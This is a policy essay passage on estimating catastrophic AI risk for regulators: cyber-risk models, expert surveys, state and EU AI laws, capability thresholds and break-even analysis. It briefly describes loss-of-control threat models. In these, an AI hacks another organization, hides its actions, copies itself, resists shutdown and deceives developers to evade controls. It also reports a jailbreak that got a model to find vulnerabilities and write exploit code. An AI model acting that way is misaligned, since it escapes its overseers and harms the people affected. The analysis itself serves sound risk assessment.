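GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* deals with this by focusing on the hardest step. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. To do huge damage, it needs what the report calls an elite exploit, a way into widely used software that gives the attacker extensive control without anyone clicking on anything. The report draws on past worms, a risk model and a pilot survey, and concludes that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop such exploits, the extra damage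 would plausibly run to billions of dollars a year.

That conditional estimate is useful because it is tied to an ability that evaluators can look for, but nobody could check it against yearly losses. An extra $5 billion a year is 1% of the total, too little to notice, and it might come from one $50 billion attack a decade. In that case, the estimate would look far too high in nine years out of ten.

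### SaferAI's nine models

Another approach is to estimate how much AI would add to particular kinds of attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models that do this, built in a project led by SaferAI, an AI risk management organization. The scenarios range from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable institutions.

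Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt causes. The team first estimated a baseline for attackers who use little or no AI, drawing on reports on known criminal groups, case studies and a specialist's review. It estimated the chance of success by splitting each attack into necessary steps and multiplying their probabilities, much as Carlsmith did for power-seeking AI. Cyber modelers have more evidence than Carlsmith had, but it is incomplete because attackers rarely publish their failures and companies often hide successful attacks to protect their reputations.

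The team then asked how the baseline would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular benchmark task and every easier one. Nine cybersecurity specialists answered for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Each specialist estimated ten quantities at five levels of task difficulty, giving a range for each of the 50 estimates. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then gave a final set.

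Repeating that for every scenario would have taken too long, so the team also used simulated experts. They gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five imaginary specialists and asked it to answer as each of them. A computer then drew values at random from the experts' ranges, multiplied them and repeated this many times, taking all the values in each run from a single expert. This avoids mixing one person's pessimistic answers with another's optimistic ones, as Bates's main calculation did.

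The best AI of autumn 2025 raised the expected yearly damage in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, ransomware against large companies and high-level espionage. According to the simulated experts, present AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts' ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which removed the very high values that had been raising the average. A regulator could mistake the resulting drop for evidence that AI makes these attacks less dangerous.

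In almost every scenario, the uncertainty about total damage grew as the assumed AI became more capable. All four quantities contributed about equally to this uncertainty, so most of it would remain even with better data on any one of them, such as the size of ransoms. In the ransomware scenario that the human experts assessed, a few very high values raised the mean above the 75th percentile of the results. A law that applies when the mean exceeds a limit could therefore be triggered even if more than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes were below that limit.

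The human and simulated experts also disagreed about the size of the increase, with the humans' estimates in places more than ten times higher. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If one assessor's estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack are each 70% lower than another's, the first assessor's estimate of total damage is 37 times lower (1 ÷ 0.3³).

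Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. Only nine of the 43 human specialists whom the team approached gave estimates, and one of them seems to have ignored the baseline, because their estimate with AI was only a third of it. The simulated experts sometimes gave lower estimates when the AI could solve harder tasks, even though the team had told them that it could also solve all the easier ones. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They publish the numbers so that critics can identify the particular value they dispute, as critics can with Carlsmith's premises.

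### Volume, success and harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried in July 2026 to turn this kind of model into a minimum standard for every AI company. They calculate the expected yearly harm from each type of attack as

N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from each success. For phishing without AI, they use 80 million attempts, a 10% success rate and $10,000 per success, which gives $80 billion. Suppose AI raised the number of attempts to 88 million and the success rate to 11%. The harm would be about $97 billion, and AI would be responsible for the extra $17 billion. Adding up the extra harm from every type of attack gives AI's total contribution.

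They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add about $68 billion in harm a year. They then multiply that figure by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, the company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them. A company can lower its own figure by checking customers' identities or restricting who may use the model, which is an important advantage over an aggregate estimate.

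The $68 billion estimate is highly uncertain. Anterola and colleagues took the worldwide total of $500 billion from Lukosiute and colleagues, then chose values for ten types of attack that add up to that total. They describe their inputs for AI's effects and for the release conditions as illustrative. If the worldwide total is $100 billion, the same model gives about $14 billion of added harm, and if it is $1 trillion, about $136 billion.

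All three results exceed $1 billion, so an official applying that limit would reach the same verdict across the whole interval. Estimates of AI extinction fall on both sides of a 1% threshold, so they would lead to different verdicts. But the three results agree only because the $1 billion limit is far below all of them. With a limit of $100 billion, the official would permit public release under the central estimate and forbid it under the high one.

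The $1 billion figure also doesn't match what the model measures. It comes from a California law that concerns damage from a single incident, while the $68 billion adds up the harm from a year of mostly small crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the law's figure only as a rough reference. About 73% of their total comes from phishing, similar frauds and simple malicious software. The model leaves out defenders' ability to use AI against those crimes. If defenders canceled all the extra harm from them, about $18 billion would remain.

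The team bases its proposed trigger on a test result rather than the dollar figure. A company would have to add safeguards once its model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network under fixed conditions. No model did so before 2026, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in six. To keep one lucky run from triggering the requirement, the rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. However, a single success meets that condition with the type of interval the team chose, so the rule needs a higher threshold.

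Anterola and colleagues could not produce even an illustrative total for biology. They argue that researchers can compare cyberattack estimates with records of actual attacks, but that no such record shows how often sophisticated modern biological attacks happen, how likely they are to succeed or how much harm they do. Righetti filled in a similar formula for biology anyway, but nobody can test the result against outcomes.

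### Estimates for loss of control

Loss of control is even harder to fit into these models. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, designed SaferAI's method to cover it eventually, but they have tested the method mainly on cyberattacks. One step is to estimate the risk without AI and then work out how much AI adds. Without AI, the risk of losing control of an AI system is zero by definition, so the modelers would have to estimate the whole risk with no existing level of harm to multiply.

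They also couldn't correct the model the way they suggest for cyber. If a cyber model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses stay flat, its builders know something is wrong. But if a model of loss of control predicts a 1% chance of catastrophe per year, a decade without one is the most likely result whether the true figure is 1% or one in a million. Ziosi and colleagues add that this kind of risk may involve a group of interacting scenarios, none of them dominant, and that a simple score can end debate too early.

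Most of the estimates published in 2025 and 2026 are therefore judgments about the outcome as a whole, like Hubinger's 10% for extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports another, from a survey of specialists. On average, they gave a probability of about 17% that AI systems pursuing goals in conflict with human ones would cause a catastrophe within five years, and 9% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. But "catastrophe" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so neither figure is an estimate of humanity permanently losing control.

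In their safety policies, AI companies address loss of control in terms of the speed of AI research. If AI systems took over much of the work of improving AI, their abilities could grow faster than people's understanding of them, which would make losing control more likely. Anterola and colleagues consider this too unprecedented to model the harm, so they looked for a common element in the companies' policies. OpenAI's policy describes progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. Anthropic's describes progress at twice the expected pace over a year. If "several months" means three, both conditions amount to an extra year of progress, because three months at five times the usual pace produce 15 months' worth and a year at double the pace produces 24. Google DeepMind's policy refers to a substantial acceleration without giving a number.

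Their proposed threshold is progress at five times the usual pace for at least three months. They measure progress with an index that combines many benchmarks. Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, and the company's best model 134 days earlier had scored 145. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year. The rate between two earlier Anthropic models was 16.4, so progress had become about 2.7 times as fast, well short of the threshold.

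Anyone with the scores can repeat this calculation, whereas an official can't repeat the one behind a panel's 17%. But the proposed threshold is less similar to Anthropic's than the arithmetic suggests. At the old rate, the company would have gained about 6 points in those 134 days. It gained 16, which is about seven months of extra progress at that rate. If the pace stayed at 2.7 times the old rate, the extra progress would soon exceed a year's worth, but the proposed threshold would never be met.

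The index also measures the speed of AI progress, not the probability of a disaster. A company could speed up by buying more computers, and a fast-improving system might still be easy to control. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress deserves more precautions whatever its cause, because it makes other risks grow faster. That is a sensible reason for a safeguard, and it doesn't require an estimate of the chance of losing control.

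### Whether break-ins can serve as data

When there are few or no past disasters to count, near misses can sometimes help estimate the probability of one. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied serious events at reactors and calculated how likely each was to lead to core damage. If one pump fails and a single backup prevents a meltdown, engineers can estimate how often that backup would also have failed, and therefore how likely a meltdown was.

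The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face looks like a candidate for this treatment, because many accounts of how people might lose control of AI include a step where it hacks into another organization's systems. Anyone who thought such an event almost impossible should now think loss of control more likely. Regulators can also learn from the details of a break-in, such as which barriers failed and how long the AI went unnoticed.

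Estimating the probability of catastrophe from the incident also requires knowing the chance that a similar break-in would lead to catastrophe. Suppose five such break-ins happen each year. The yearly risk is 0.5% if each independently has a one in a thousand chance of leading to catastrophe, and 41% if each has a one in ten chance. Counting incidents can establish how many happen each year, but not which of those chances is right.

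Engineers can fill this gap for a reactor because they know which safeguards remain and have tested them. For an AI system, the remaining steps might include copying itself to other computers, obtaining money and resisting shutdown. Evaluators can test some of these separately, but nobody knows how often people would fail to stop a system doing all of them at once.

A longer record would help only slowly. If 30 break-ins passed without a catastrophe, an official could be 95% confident that the chance per break-in had been below about 10%. That assumes all 30 systems were about equally dangerous, but AI companies keep releasing more capable ones. It also assumes that people notice the important incidents. A system that hid its actions would be missing from the record, so the count would be least reliable for the systems that most deserved attention.

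### Eighteen risks at 10% or more

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 kinds of AI risk, including cyberattacks, fraud, unemployment and environmental harm. Each expert rated the severity only of risks within their expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030.

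If organizations continued their existing practices, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The average was 21% for weapons and cyberattacks together and 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With practical precautions, the average fell for every risk, but stayed above 10% for five of them and at 5% or more for all 24.

Those percentages depend heavily on the definition of catastrophe. An outcome qualified if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The researchers raised the financial threshold from the pilot version's $10 billion because some risks already caused more damage than that every year. Even $100 billion is low for cybercrime, since Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that a 20% rise would cost that much in a year. An expert who expected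 a large increase in ordinary fraud could therefore give a high probability of catastrophe without expecting any deaths.

Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to these definitions could move individual risks across the 10% line, which they call a descriptive reference level, not an objective threshold. But they also write that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, probably requiring mandatory precautions. A legislature that followed this reasoning would attach legal duties to a line the researchers chose to describe their results.

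Some of the averages are too close to the threshold even with the definitions fixed. The average for false information was 12.8%, with a 95% interval from 8.9% to 18.1%. That interval reflects only how precisely the survey measured the average opinion of such experts, not how widely they disagreed or how far all of them might be from the truth.

The experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, as opposed to milder harm. Saeri and colleagues report more disagreement about risks with no historical base rate, such as AI pursuing its own goals, than about risks with some precedent, such as cybercrime. This supports using domain-level estimates where records exist. A law that treated every domain the same way would rely on the weakest estimates as much as the strongest.

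The panel may also have been more worried than AI experts in general, since some members had put themselves forward and all were judging subjects they specialized in. The researchers acknowledge both possibilities and note that they chose people for their knowledge of AI risks, not for a record of accurate forecasts.

### Putting the risks back together

An official who wants an overall figure needs the probability that *at least one* of the catastrophes happens, which depends on how the risks are related. She can't get it by adding up the survey's separate estimates, because 18 risks at 10% each come to 180%.

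In the table, each of the 18 risks has a probability of exactly 10%. In the two middle rows, the risks exist only if the future is dangerous, perhaps because AI improves very quickly, and in that case they are independent of one another.

| How the 18 risks are related | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All happen together or none does | 10% |
| A dangerous future is 25% likely, and each risk is then 40% | 25% |
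| A dangerous future is 50% likely, and each risk is then 20% | 49% |
| All are independent | 85% |

The last figure is 1 − 0.9¹⁸. The probability could be even higher, because some catastrophes could make others less likely. A cyberattack that destroyed the world's data centers, for example, would reduce the danger from AI systems running in them. If ten of the risks were mutually exclusive, their probabilities alone would add up to 100%.

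Every expert could therefore agree on all 18 estimates and still disagree about whether the combined probability exceeded a limit of 20% or 50%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about the combined probability, and they caution readers against inferring that at least one catastrophe is likely. They expect the risks to be correlated, which makes 85% too high if the individual estimates are right, but they haven't measured how strongly.

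An official can't get that measurement from the answers, because different groups of experts assessed different risks. The categories also overlap. If an AI system helped somebody make a biological weapon, the resulting epidemic could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", so if she treated the two as separate, she would count the same deaths twice. She could ask a new panel for the chance of at least one catastrophe, but its answer would be another aggregate estimate, because a $100 billion fraud and the end of humanity would both count toward it.

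## What regulators use instead, and what probabilities can still do

The European Union, California and New York decide which companies have duties under their frontier AI laws based on the computing power used to train a model, the company's revenue and incidents that have already happened. Probabilities play a smaller part, and none of these laws uses an aggregate estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

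### Three laws

These are the main triggers as of December 2026:

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing operations used in training | More than 10²⁵ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Yearly revenue | No minimum | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | Over $500 million for the heavier duties |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 15 days | 72 hours |
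| In effect from | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU law puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model falls into this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. A company can contest the classification by showing that its model's capabilities don't present a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Amendments that took effect in July 2026 delayed the rules for many high-risk uses of AI and gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The law still classifies general-purpose models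 by their capabilities.

Companies can show compliance by following the Act's Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code requires them to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company estimates the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or words, and sets risk tiers defined mainly by what the model can do. Probability estimates for specific risks therefore have a formal role in European regulation, but the companies make those estimates themselves, and no fixed percentage triggers a legal duty.

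California's law covers "catastrophic risk", a much narrower concept than p(doom). The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

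Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they identify and reduce these risks, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. New York's version, the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has nearly the same definitions and duties. The governor signed it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

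Deciding whether a risk is "foreseeable and material" requires a judgment about probability, and two assessors could disagree. That matters less than it would under the imaginary 1% statute, because every company above the size limits must publish a framework, and nobody has to estimate how dangerous its models are before that duty applies.

The judgment matters more in deciding which incidents a company must report. Of the four kinds listed in both state laws, three require an injury or actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". An event like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, if it injured nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage, would count only as the fourth kind. The model's developer could argue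 that the risk hadn't materially increased, and a regulator would have no number to counter that argument.

Computing power is a poor measure of danger, because a company that trained an equally dangerous model with slightly less computation would escape the law. But a company can calculate how much computation it will use before training begins. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using computation only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. California's law requires a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year from January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check. A panel's estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe would do badly on both criteria.

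SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This rule would be very hard to use against an executive who announces a p(doom) of 25% or zero, because such an estimate usually concerns AI in general rather than the company's own models, and nobody could prove it false.

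### The June 2026 directive

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using either version, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its customers' nationality immediately, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

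The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department relied on two legal powers. It can place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and it can require an export license when there is an "unacceptable risk" that foreign military intelligence services, such as China's or Russia's, will obtain a product. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for seeing such a risk, but calls a license requirement for every foreign person in the world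 unprecedented. Officials had also long treated remote use of software as outside export law.

An unacceptable risk combines a probability with a harm, but the department published no figure for either. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out soon afterward that the department hadn't published the order or the reasons for it. Some observers suspected the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labeled a supply chain risk in February.

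Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that every known safeguard has some narrow weakness, so applying this standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But if it is right about the safeguards, the standard has the same defect as a risk limit of one in 100 million, because every model would immediately fail it.

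Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. On June 26 the government let a group of trusted US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both versions. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The department kept the option to reimpose the controls. Meanwhile, a customer with employees in Canada had sued to strike down the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's authority.

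An aggregate estimate would have been little use to the officials. A single jailbreak would barely change anyone's probability of AI catastrophe, and that probability wouldn't identify which model to restrict or which fault to repair. Because the order concerned a specific weakness in one product, the company could fix it and have the order lifted in 18 days. But officials can also act arbitrarily without using a probability. Nobody outside the government knew what level of risk had triggered the order, so other companies couldn't tell whether their own models would be restricted next.

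Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily someone could find them. A company could use a published score of this kind to know in advance when to expect an order. The need for such a score may grow because Senate negotiators want to give the federal government statutory power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Their draft would also override state AI laws.

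### From risk limits to capability limits

Koessler and colleagues propose a way to use probabilities without making them the trigger. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then models how an AI system could lead to harm, to find the capability at which the risk would pass that limit. It tests AI systems for that capability and requires more safeguards when a system has it.

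Righetti's estimates for biological attack can show how this works. Suppose a regulator decides that an AI model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance that a lone actor causes an epidemic. For science graduates, Righetti's model assumes 20 million people, a 26% chance of success outside the laboratory, 0.03 attempts a year per million capable people and a 20% chance that a released virus causes an epidemic. If AI raises the share of graduates who can make a virus by *u* percentage points and changes nothing else, the added risk in percentage points is

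20 million × 26% × (0.03 ÷ 1 million) × 20% × *u* ≈ 0.031 × *u*.

This reaches 0.1 when *u* is about 3.2, so the regulator could require extra safeguards once a controlled trial showed that a model raised graduates' success rate by 3.2 percentage points.

A critic could fairly say that the threshold still depends on a probability, only a less visible one. Righetti's 90% interval for the number of people who would try runs from 0.003 to 0.3 in a million. With the same limit on risk, the low end gives a capability threshold of 32 points and the high end gives 0.32 points. A company that failed the test at 3.2 points could complain that the result depended on an estimate of terrorists' motives, made before the company had a chance to dispute it.

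The complaint is correct, but there are still good reasons to put the judgment there. The regulator makes it once, before knowing which company it will affect, and can publish the calculation and invite objections. After that, the result depends on a test that both sides can repeat. Koessler and colleagues add that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to rationalize whatever risk it finds as acceptable. Using the same limit for biological and cyber risks also keeps a regulator from accidentally tolerating far more expected deaths from one than from the other.

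The judgment behind the 3.2-point threshold would be more dangerous if people forgot that the threshold depends on it. The threshold would become too strict if governments got better at catching would-be attackers, and too loose if more people attempted attacks. Testing an AI model would not reveal either change. A law that used such a threshold should therefore state the risk limit behind it and require the regulator to recalculate the threshold regularly.

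The test also has to be precise enough for the threshold. The laboratory trial with 153 novices was far too small to measure a rise of 3.2 points. At the success rates in that trial, a new trial would need more than 1,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. A regulator might have to use a cheaper test that measures the danger less directly.

Companies have mostly set capability thresholds without first stating a risk limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 review of 12 companies' safety policies, found that none stated a risk tolerance, meaning the greatest risk a company will accept, as both a probability and a severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say how likely such harm would have to be before the company stopped. xAI gave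 a figure of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage for misuse, but did not state a tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind said it did not attach explicit risk criteria to its thresholds for misaligned AI.

None of the 12 explained how it had set its risk tolerance or showed that its safeguards would keep risk within that level. The capability thresholds were often vague, with phrases like "meaningful uplift" left undefined. None set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Policies may have improved since the review, but at the time an outsider couldn't have reconstructed the calculation behind any company's thresholds.

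This is a weakness in the state laws, because they let large developers define their own thresholds. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but a company that commits to little has little to break, and according to the review, it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable. Legislators would then have to state that level openly, which the companies have avoided doing.

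### Aircraft, reactors and benzene

Some regulators do set numerical limits on risk. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Regulators derived this limit from a base rate. At the time, serious accidents happened about once in a million flight-hours, and roughly a tenth of them came from failures in the aircraft's systems, or about one in ten million flight-hours. Regulators assumed that a plane has about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided by 100, which gives one in a billion for each.

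No manufacturer tests a plane for a billion hours. Engineers measure how often individual parts fail and use those rates to calculate the risk for the whole plane, so the result depends on their model of the plane, which can be badly wrong. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and counter a fault in the flight-control software of the 737 MAX. After two crashes within five months killed 346 people, regulators around the world grounded the plane in 2019, and Boeing redesigned the software. The limit of one in a billion did not prevent the crashes, but they revealed the mistaken assumption, and regulators could make Boeing correct it.

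The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals in 1986, seven years after it had stopped relying on the overall risk estimate in the Reactor Safety Study. One goal is that reactor accidents should raise a nearby resident's risk of dying soon after an accident by no more than 0.1%. That risk was about five in 10,000 a year, so the limit is about five in ten million a year, which is too low to check by counting deaths near power plants.

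The commission therefore also uses subsidiary targets for events earlier in the chain. Damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large early release of radiation less than once in 100,000. If such a release had a 5% chance of killing a particular resident, the second target would keep that person's risk below five in ten million. Engineers can't observe the frequency of core damage directly either, but they have records of the pump failures, valve failures and human errors that could cause it. Koessler and colleagues report that the commission uses its goals to judge whether plants in general need new requirements. That is less demanding than shutting down a plant whenever a calculated figure exceeds a limit.

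British nuclear regulators set two limits, which leaves room for uncertainty between them. A yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the limits, operators in many industries must reduce the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. A pair of limits for AI would need to be much further apart, because a hundredfold gap would not contain even the middle half of the estimates that forecasters gave for a human-caused epidemic in 2028 before they saw the laboratory trial's results.

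American courts have also had to decide how much evidence an agency needs to set a risk limit. In the late 1970s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tried to lower the limit on benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. Benzene causes leukemia, and the agency reasoned that since nobody had found a safe level, it should set the lowest limit industry could achieve. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in 1980. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for a plurality that the agency first had to show that the existing limit left workers facing a "significant risk" and that the new one would reduce it.

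Stevens wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly isn't significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapor significant. He didn't require a precise calculation, and he allowed OSHA to err on the side of caution as long as reputable scientific opinion supported its assumptions. OSHA went back to the data on exposed workers and estimated that a working lifetime at the old limit would cause about 95 extra leukemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with about ten at one part per million. It set the limit at one part per million after all in 1987, so the evidence requirement had left workers under the weaker limit for seven more years.

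The decision interpreted one workplace safety law, so it wouldn't automatically govern a law on AI. But it shows what a company might demand in court. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 is nearly four times Stevens's one in a thousand, so an aggregate estimate could easily be large enough. The government would have more trouble showing that reputable science supported the number, and even more trouble showing how much restricting one company would reduce the risk. OSHA could eventually do both because researchers had compared workers who had breathed different amounts of benzene.

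AI also lacks an obvious unit of exposure. Regulators state limits per flight-hour, per reactor-year or per working lifetime, so an operator who does more of the risky activity has more risk to account for. A limit for AI could apply per model, per training run or per conversation. If people had a billion conversations with AI models every day, a limit of one catastrophe per billion conversations would allow one catastrophe a day. A limit per model would treat a system with a hundred users the same as one with a hundred million. Some dangers, such as a model escaping during training, don't depend on how many people use the model.

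### Break-even analysis

Governments also have to decide how much to spend on AI safety, and for this an aggregate estimate can be useful even when it is very uncertain. An official doesn't need to know the probability itself, only whether it is above the level at which a measure pays for itself. If a catastrophe would cost *L*, and a measure costs *C* a year and removes a fraction *f* of that year's risk, the measure is worth its cost when the annual probability is above

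*C* ÷ (*f* × *L*).

Suppose a catastrophe costs $100 trillion, a little less than the world now produces in a year, and a measure removes a tenth of the risk. If the measure costs $10 billion a year, its expected benefit exceeds its cost when the annual risk is above 0.1%. If it costs $1 billion a year, the threshold is 0.01%.

The 2022 tournament's median estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly over 78 years, come to about 0.03% a year among superforecasters and 0.16% among AI experts. The results are as follows:

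| Cost per year | Break-even risk | Superforecasters (0.03%) | AI experts (0.16%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.1% | Not worth it | Worth it |
| $1 billion | 0.01% | Worth it | Worth it |

An official who can't tell which group is right can still approve the $1 billion measure, because both estimates support it. The disagreement matters for the $10 billion measure, so she would need better evidence or a cheaper plan. A pooled estimate would hide this difference between the two decisions.

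The other assumptions need the same scrutiny as the probability. If the $1 billion measure removed a hundredth of the risk instead of a tenth, its break-even probability would rise to 0.1% and the groups would disagree about it too. The $100 trillion loss is also debatable. The tournament's definition of a catastrophe requires at least 800 million deaths, so the loss is at most $125,000 per death. If the loss were $1 quadrillion, both groups would support even the $10 billion measure.

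Spreading the risk evenly over the century also affects the answer. The same forecasters' estimates for catastrophe by 2030 come to only about 0.001% and 0.04% a year. Neither estimate would justify spending $10 billion a year before 2030, and the superforecasters' lower estimate wouldn't justify $1 billion either. A research program might still be worth starting early if its results reduced the risk in later decades, but the official would then have to compare its total cost with its total effect instead of judging each year separately.

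A rough ranking may be enough for setting priorities. The tournament's superforecasters thought extinction from AI by 2100 about 95 times as likely as extinction from natural causes, and the experts thought it about 750 times as likely. A government that spends money on finding dangerous asteroids therefore has a reason to fund research on AI risk, whichever group it trusts. But it shouldn't spend 95 times as much on that research as on asteroids, because a dollar may buy much more safety from asteroids than from AI.

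A mistaken budget is easier to tolerate than a mistaken halt because a government can raise or lower its spending a little each year, whereas a company under a halt order must stop. Taxpayers also share the cost of research, and nobody has to prove that a particular company created the danger. But break-even analysis stops being useful if the assumed loss is large enough. Counting everyone who might live in the future can make the loss so great that any measure passes, no matter how expensive it is or how small the risk.

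### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on a government that wants to restrict AI development, but they still favor policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

Others reply that unreliable estimates don't justify inaction any more than they justify action. If an official can't tell whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%, she is no more entitled to assume the first than the second. Letting a company go ahead also puts part of the risk on people who never agreed to it, and liberal governments have long restricted people who endanger others.

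The reply is right about the evidence, but it doesn't settle who should bear the burden of proof. Legislatures have assigned it differently for different dangers. In the benzene case, the government had to show that the chemical was dangerous before it could tighten the limit. A drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, and the government may refuse permission without proving that the drug would hurt anyone. The EU's rule for large AI models is closer to the rule for drugs, since a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations has to meet the duties unless it can show that the model doesn't present a systemic risk.

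Putting the burden of proof on companies is reasonable only if they can meet it. Drug companies can do so by running clinical trials. An AI company can show that its model doesn't help novices make a virus, but it has no comparable way to show that the model won't contribute to human extinction. A law that required that proof would be a ban, while a law that required the government to prove that a model would contribute to extinction would never apply. Because neither side can produce the evidence, the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof. This is a good reason to write laws around narrower claims that someone can test.

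The risk needed to justify a restriction also depends on what the restriction costs. Suppose a worldwide halt to frontier training cost $1 trillion a year and removed half of the risk. If a catastrophe caused a loss of $100 trillion, the halt would break even at an annual risk of 2%. Both tournament medians are far below that, and Hubinger's 10% over a decade, or about 1% a year, is also below it. The reported estimate of 70% within three years is far above it. If the loss were $1 quadrillion, the break-even point would be 0.2%, so Hubinger's estimate would support the halt and the experts' median would fall just short. Requiring a company to report incidents costs so little by comparison that almost none of these disagreements affects the case for it.

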